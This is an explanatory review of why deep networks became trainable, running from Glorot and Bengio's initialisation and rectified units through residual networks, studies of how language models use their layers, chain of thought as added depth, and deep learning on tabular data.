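In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) examined why ordinary training works poorly on deep networks. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units, mainly on computer-generated images of one or two simple shapes. With sigmoid units, the last hidden layer's outputs quickly fell to almost 0, where the sigmoid is flat and little gradient gets through. A network with four hidden layers began to recover only after long training, and one with five never did.

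The usual starting weights caused a further problem. Researchers drew each weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer, which gives each weight a variance of 1/(3n). If the layers are equally wide and their units are still in the nearly linear part of the tanh curve, each layer multiplies the variance of the backward signal by n × 1/(3n) = 1/3, so 1/243 of the variance is left after five layers.

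Glorot and Bengio instead drew the weights between −√6/√(n + m) and √6/√(n + m), where m is the number of units in the next layer. When the layers are equally wide, the factor of 1/3 becomes 1. For layers of 1,000 units, this widens the range only from ±0.032 to ±0.055. On the shapes task, the change reduced the error of a deep tanh network from about 27% to 16%.

The calculation describes only the start of training, and Glorot and Bengio found that the signal soon stopped shrinking towards the lower layers even with the old weights. Still, the result casts doubt on the earlier comparisons, because Erhan and colleagues had used the old range, a poor starting point, for their networks without pre-training. They had checked whether the size of the weights explained the benefit of pre-training by drawing random weights with the same distribution as pre-trained ones, and found little improvement.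 But they reported this check only for networks with one and two hidden layers, where a shrinking signal would matter least.

Bengio also used the shapes task to compare deep networks directly with a kernel method. Fleuret, in *Parameter initialization*, quotes test errors of 59.47% for a Gaussian support vector machine and 50.47% for a tanh network of depth five with the new starting weights, both after training on 100,000 images.

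Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, replaced sigmoid and tanh units with rectified linear units. These have a slope of 1 for every positive input, so active units do not shrink the gradient. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, the error was 16.4% without pre-training and 16.5% with it. Pre-training was no longer necessary for good results, though on MNIST it still reduced the error from 1.43% to 1.20%.

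In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain, fully connected networks by backpropagation on graphics processors, without pre-training or rectified units. They continually distorted the MNIST images to provide new examples. Their best network had five hidden layers and an error of 0.35%. The record for a pre-trained convolutional network had been 0.39%, according to the tutorial slide *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*.

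The difference is only four test images, but Cireşan and colleagues had shown that a deep, fully connected network could be trained well without pre-training. Their network with two hidden layers had an error of 0.49%. The five-layer network's lower error is weaker evidence for depth than it looks, because that network had about nine times as many weights.

### Whether local minima were the obstacle

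Bengio had suspected that networks without pre-training got stuck in poor local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. He called them "apparent" local minima and listed whether they exist as an open question. Erhan and colleagues tested some trained networks by moving the weights in seven random gradient directions. The loss rose in all of them, as it would at a local minimum, but seven directions are very few in a space with one dimension for each weight.

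Dauphin, Pascanu, Bengio and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* that saddle points were a more likely obstacle than local minima. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Training can slow down there and appear stuck. If each of 100 directions were independently as likely to curve up as down, the chance that all curved upwards, as at a local minimum, would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Real loss functions are not random in this way, but in small networks the team found, as expected, that points with a zero gradient and a high loss had more downward directions than those with a low loss.

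Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2015), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, measured the loss along a straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights, and found that it usually fell steadily. However, Safran and Shamir (2018), in *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that poor local minima do exist in some small networks. They also found that adding a few extra units made training much less likely to end in one. This fits the experience that large networks rarely have the problem, but it does not establish what had stopped the networks of 2009 from training well.

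Bengio also proposed using a curriculum to reach better solutions, with training starting on easy examples and gradually moving to harder ones. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, found almost no benefit on standard image benchmarks, though a curriculum helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

Bengio later gave up the claim that layer-wise pre-training was crucial. In a 2015 *Nature* review, he, LeCun and Hinton wrote that it had turned out to be necessary only for small data sets. In their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), Bengio, Ian Goodfellow and Aaron Courville credited the method with reviving interest in deep networks but wrote that fully connected ones can be trained without it. They reported that researchers had by then largely abandoned unsupervised pre-training except in language processing, where huge amounts of unlabelled text were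 available.

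## What large networks built since 2012 show

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a network now known as AlexNet. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, described the network that won in 2015, and He's slides for the paper compare it with earlier entries:

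| Year | Entry | Layers | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Winner | Shallow | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 8 | 16.4% |
| 2014 | VGG | 19 | 7.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Residual network | 152 | 3.57% |

AlexNet had five convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled photographs. They left out unsupervised pre-training to keep things simple, though they expected it would help.

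They also tested whether the network needed all its layers. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy (the share of photographs for which the best guess is right) by about two percentage points. Each of these layers held only around 1% of the weights, so having fewer weights can hardly explain the loss. But convolutional layers reuse their weights across the image, so removing one takes away a much larger share of the computation.

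### Residual networks

The entries in the table differ in many ways besides depth, so He and his co-authors ran more controlled comparisons. They trained "plain" networks, which stack one layer on another, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The 56-layer network had a higher error than the 20-layer one on both the training images and new ones. Overfitting would have lowered the training error, so the problem was optimisation.

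The result is odd because a deeper network can always imitate a shallower one. He and colleagues point out that the first 20 layers could do what the smaller network does while the other 36 pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution or anything as good. 1cademy's *Plain versus Residual Baseline Architectures*, a summary of the ImageNet experiments, gives a top-1 error of 28.54% for a plain 34-layer network and 27.94% for an 18-layer one. It also rules out vanishing gradients as the cause, since the networks rescaled their signals at each layer to keep the gradients from vanishing.

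Kaiming He and his co-authors added shortcuts that carry a block's input around the block. If the layers in the block compute F(x), the block outputs x + F(x). The block can then pass its input on unchanged by making F(x) zero, which is easier to learn than copying x through several non-linear layers. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 25.03%, and the 18-layer network had 27.88%. He and his colleagues note that the shortcuts add no weights, so the improvement from adding them did not come from making the network bigger.

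Adding layers helped only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 1,202 layers had a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for one with 110 layers, although both fitted the training images almost perfectly. Kaiming He and his co-authors suspected overfitting.

### Unlabelled data and language models

While image recognition was succeeding with labels, language models revived much of Bengio's case for learning without them. He argued that labelled examples are scarce and unlabelled ones plentiful. He also thought that a learner that does not know its future tasks should learn as much as it can about the world they will come from, and that a good representation would make those tasks easier to learn. He repeated his case for training one layer at a time.

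All of these reasons except the last apply to language models. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in unlabelled text. Developers then train the same network on far smaller sets of examples to follow instructions or work through problems. They don't need to know every task in advance, because users can describe a new task in words.

The layer-wise part of the method has largely gone. Developers train all the layers together by backpropagation, which Bengio had listed as an open question for unsupervised learning in deep belief networks. Text prediction makes this easy, because the probability of a passage is a product of one prediction per token:

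P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The network computes each factor directly by scoring every token in its vocabulary, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient without the sampling that restricted Boltzmann machines need. Models such as BERT (2018) predict hidden words from the words on both sides, which is close to what a denoising autoencoder does.

Training in stages has had a modest revival. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained language models that started with a few layers and gained four more at each stage, copied from the middle of the network. Their best version with 1.7 billion parameters (weights and offsets) solved 18.6% of a set of mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8% for the same design trained at full depth from the start. The two predicted ordinary text equally well. Growing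 the models also made training 29% faster. After further training on mathematical text, the scores on word problems were closer, at 24.6% and 23.3%. Like Bengio's method, this one adds layers gradually, but it trains the whole network to predict the next token at every stage instead of giving each layer a separate objective.

### Depth and width at equal size

Larger networks usually have more layers, wider layers and more training data, so their success does not show what depth contributes. In *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis compared networks of similar size but different depth. On CIFAR-10, their network with 40 layers and 8.9 million weights did slightly better than a thin one with 1,001 layers and 10.2 million weights, and trained about eight times faster. Beyond a few dozen layers, using weights to widen the network helped more than using them to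 deepen it.

Lei Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana tested much shallower networks in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014). They used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, and networks with about 12 million weights. Trained on the labels, a network with three hidden layers misidentified 21.9% of speech sounds and one with a single hidden layer misidentified 23.1%. Ba and Caruana then trained a network with a single non-linear hidden layer to reproduce the output scores of a group of deep convolutional networks, and it misidentified 21.6%.

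A shallow network of ordinary size could therefore represent a function as good as the three-layer network's, but training on labels had not produced it. This weakens Bengio's inference from the depth separation theorems, at least for this task, since depth seems to have helped with learning more than with representation. The shallow network still needed deep networks to learn from, and imitation was harder with images. Urban, Caruana and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained to imitate deep ones on CIFAR-10 needed several convolutional layers to approach their accuracy with a similar number of weights.

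Jackson Petty and colleagues (2023) traded depth against width in language models at fixed sizes of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and tested whether the models could handle new combinations of familiar parts. According to the study's abstract, deeper models did better, but the benefits diminished rapidly. Later papers disagree about what the study found. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, cite it as showing that extra depth does not help.

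Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, used about 200 language models of different shapes to split the loss into terms for width, depth and the amount of data, plus a part that no model can remove. They estimated that the width term falls in inverse proportion to width raised to the power 0.98, and the depth term in inverse proportion to depth raised to the power 1.2, give or take 0.3. If both powers are 1, doubling the number of layers halves only the depth term. Doubling the width as well halves both terms but takes eight times as many parameters, because parameter count grows with depth times the square of width. On these estimates, developers should increase depth and width roughly in proportion.

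### How language models use their layers

Language models are usually transformers, which also have shortcuts. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the stream entering layer l, aₗ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and mₗ is the output of a small feed-forward network. Researchers can measure how much each layer adds, or skip a layer and see what changes.

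Csordás and his co-authors did both with Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, mainly on ten grade-school maths problems. Layers in the second half added much less to the stream, relative to the stream's size, than those in the first half. Skipping a later layer had little effect on what other layers computed for later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and his co-authors concluded that the later layers mostly adjust next-token probabilities and do not compute intermediate results for later use.

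The models did not shift computation to later layers for harder problems, either in competition mathematics or in questions that require combining several facts. This test used 20 examples per difficulty level. Csordás and his co-authors also tried to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. Even so, deeper models generally scored higher among 132 publicly available models, and depth still predicted performance after controlling for other aspects of scale.

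Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured effective depth, the number of layers that contribute substantially, in several ways. One measure is the layer at which updates switch from cancelling what is already in the stream to reinforcing it. The others use the "logit lens", which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to show what it would predict if it stopped there. They record where the difference from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap between the five likeliest tokens and the final five first exceeds 0.3. On grade-school maths, the effective share of layers in Qwen 2.5 models was:

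| Parameters | Layers | Switch to reinforcing | Difference halved | Overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues describe the share of layers used as stable across model sizes, but this overstates its stability when it is measured by the switch to reinforcing. The choice of measure affects the share more than model size does. The 32-billion-parameter model uses 73% of its layers by one measure and 94% by another. They acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. In one case, a model had an effective depth of 1 by one logit-lens measure and 23 by the other. They found no consistent increase in effective depth on harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning.

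Liu and his co-authors tested Bengio's idea that layers build higher and higher abstractions, citing his monograph. If a model worked this way, simple inputs should stop changing after a few layers, while complex ones would keep changing. But in Pythia-410m, a small language model, 99.6% of tokens changed by similar small amounts in all the middle layers. The exceptions were mostly the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each layer made a smaller change.

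Liu and colleagues suggest that the layers work like estimators whose errors partly cancel. Suppose each of ℓ layers makes an independent error proportional to 1/ℓ. Like the steps of a random walk, the errors then add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near the best solution, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ, close to the measured rate. They saw the same rate in small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network with unrelated random weights in each layer. When all the layers of the imitated network had the same weights, the loss eventually fell much faster, at about 1/ℓ³.

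A matching rate is indirect evidence, and Liu and his co-authors say they cannot rule out other mechanisms. They also allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of similar layers perform different functions. For example, when Pythia-12b completes a sentence about where the Space Needle is, one group of layers seems to retrieve facts about the building, and a later group seems to select "Seattle".

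More controlled tests have found that some models do use more layers for harder tasks. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related. If John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, it takes two steps to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories needed two to ten steps, and each answer was a single token. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers to easy stories emerged several layers earlier than correct answers to hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

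The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models after fine-tuning on the task. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, answers to harder stories emerged in later layers, especially in larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models in which only the attention weights changed handled longer stories and kept their language ability, but their answers emerged at similar depths regardless of difficulty. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model may need some of its layers for ordinary language processing, leaving fewer for reasoning.

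Models show a similar pattern on ordinary text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) found that they settle on words such as "the" and "of" earlier than on nouns and verbs. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions.

*Write Back the Δ* (2026) cites work in which some models tolerated the loss of up to half their deeper layers, but it cautions that a layer with a small contribution may still compute something useful. The models in that work lost accuracy on mathematics, as Csordás and his co-authors note. According to research described in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), the objective used to test layers can also affect which ones look redundant.

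Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) attributes the redundancy to the architecture rather than a fault in training. The architecture may encourage redundancy, but the amount also depends on training. When Kapl and colleagues changed only the training, by adding layers gradually, their models used the later layers more. On one reasoning task, the conventionally trained model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

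### Serial computation through generated text

A language model can also perform more sequential steps by writing more text. While it reads a prompt, each layer uses only what the layer below has computed, so the longest path through an 80-layer model is 80 layers, regardless of the prompt's length. When the model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input for the next one and goes through all the layers again. By the time the model has written 1,000 tokens, the longest path is about 80,000 layers.

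To work out where five cups end up after hundreds of pairwise swaps, a model using a single pass must combine all the swaps within a fixed number of layers. If it instead writes down the new order after every swap, each step is easy. Curth and her co-authors credit William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal with the insight that writing out intermediate steps, called "chain of thought", works by adding depth in this way.

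Bengio noted that the depth of a recursive computation grows in proportion to the number of iterations. By his definition, a model that writes 1,000 tokens performs a very deep computation, and it needs no extra parameters to do so because it applies the same weights each time. Hu and his co-authors think that reasoning models' gains come from longer reasoning text, since the models' effective depth per token did not increase. This is plausible, but they did not test it by limiting the length of the text.

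Csordás and his co-authors point out two drawbacks of written steps. The model has to express its intermediate results in discrete symbols, and it learns to write steps mainly where its training text includes them. People rarely write out every line of their arithmetic, so that text leaves out many steps.

Recursion can happen inside the network instead. Csordás and his co-authors compared a standard transformer with one that applies the same layers repeatedly, each with 244 million parameters. They tested both on arithmetic problems longer than those in training. When trained to predict only the answers, the repeating model scored 63% and the standard one 48%. When the models were also trained to predict the questions, the repeating model scored lower than the standard one, 36% to 41%.

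### Tree ensembles and tabular data

Boosted decision trees, which have a depth of only 3 by Bengio's count, long matched or outperformed deep networks on tables of data such as customer records or medical measurements. Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared the methods on 45 data sets in *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (2022). With about 10,000 training examples, the trees were more accurate, even after extensive tuning of the networks.

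Two of their experiments help explain why. When they smoothed the training targets, the trees lost accuracy but the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the trees had been fitting irregular patterns that the networks missed. Bengio had expected shallow learners to struggle with irregular functions, though he was concerned with functions that vary far more than the training examples can show. In the other experiment, they mixed the columns together by rotating the data, and the networks then did better than the trees. Columns such as age or income are already meaningful features, and trees benefit from using them one at a time. A network for images has to learn its own features because pixels are not meaningful in this way.

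Deep networks have since caught up on many tables, with the help of pre-training. In 2025, Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues described TabPFN in *Nature*. It is a transformer trained on more than 100 million artificial data sets, and it predicts the missing labels in a new table without changing its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods, including boosted trees, did after four hours of tuning. On *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 data sets, pre-trained models also did best on small tables. On larger ones, other deep networks matched boosted trees if researchers tuned them for long enough and combined several models.
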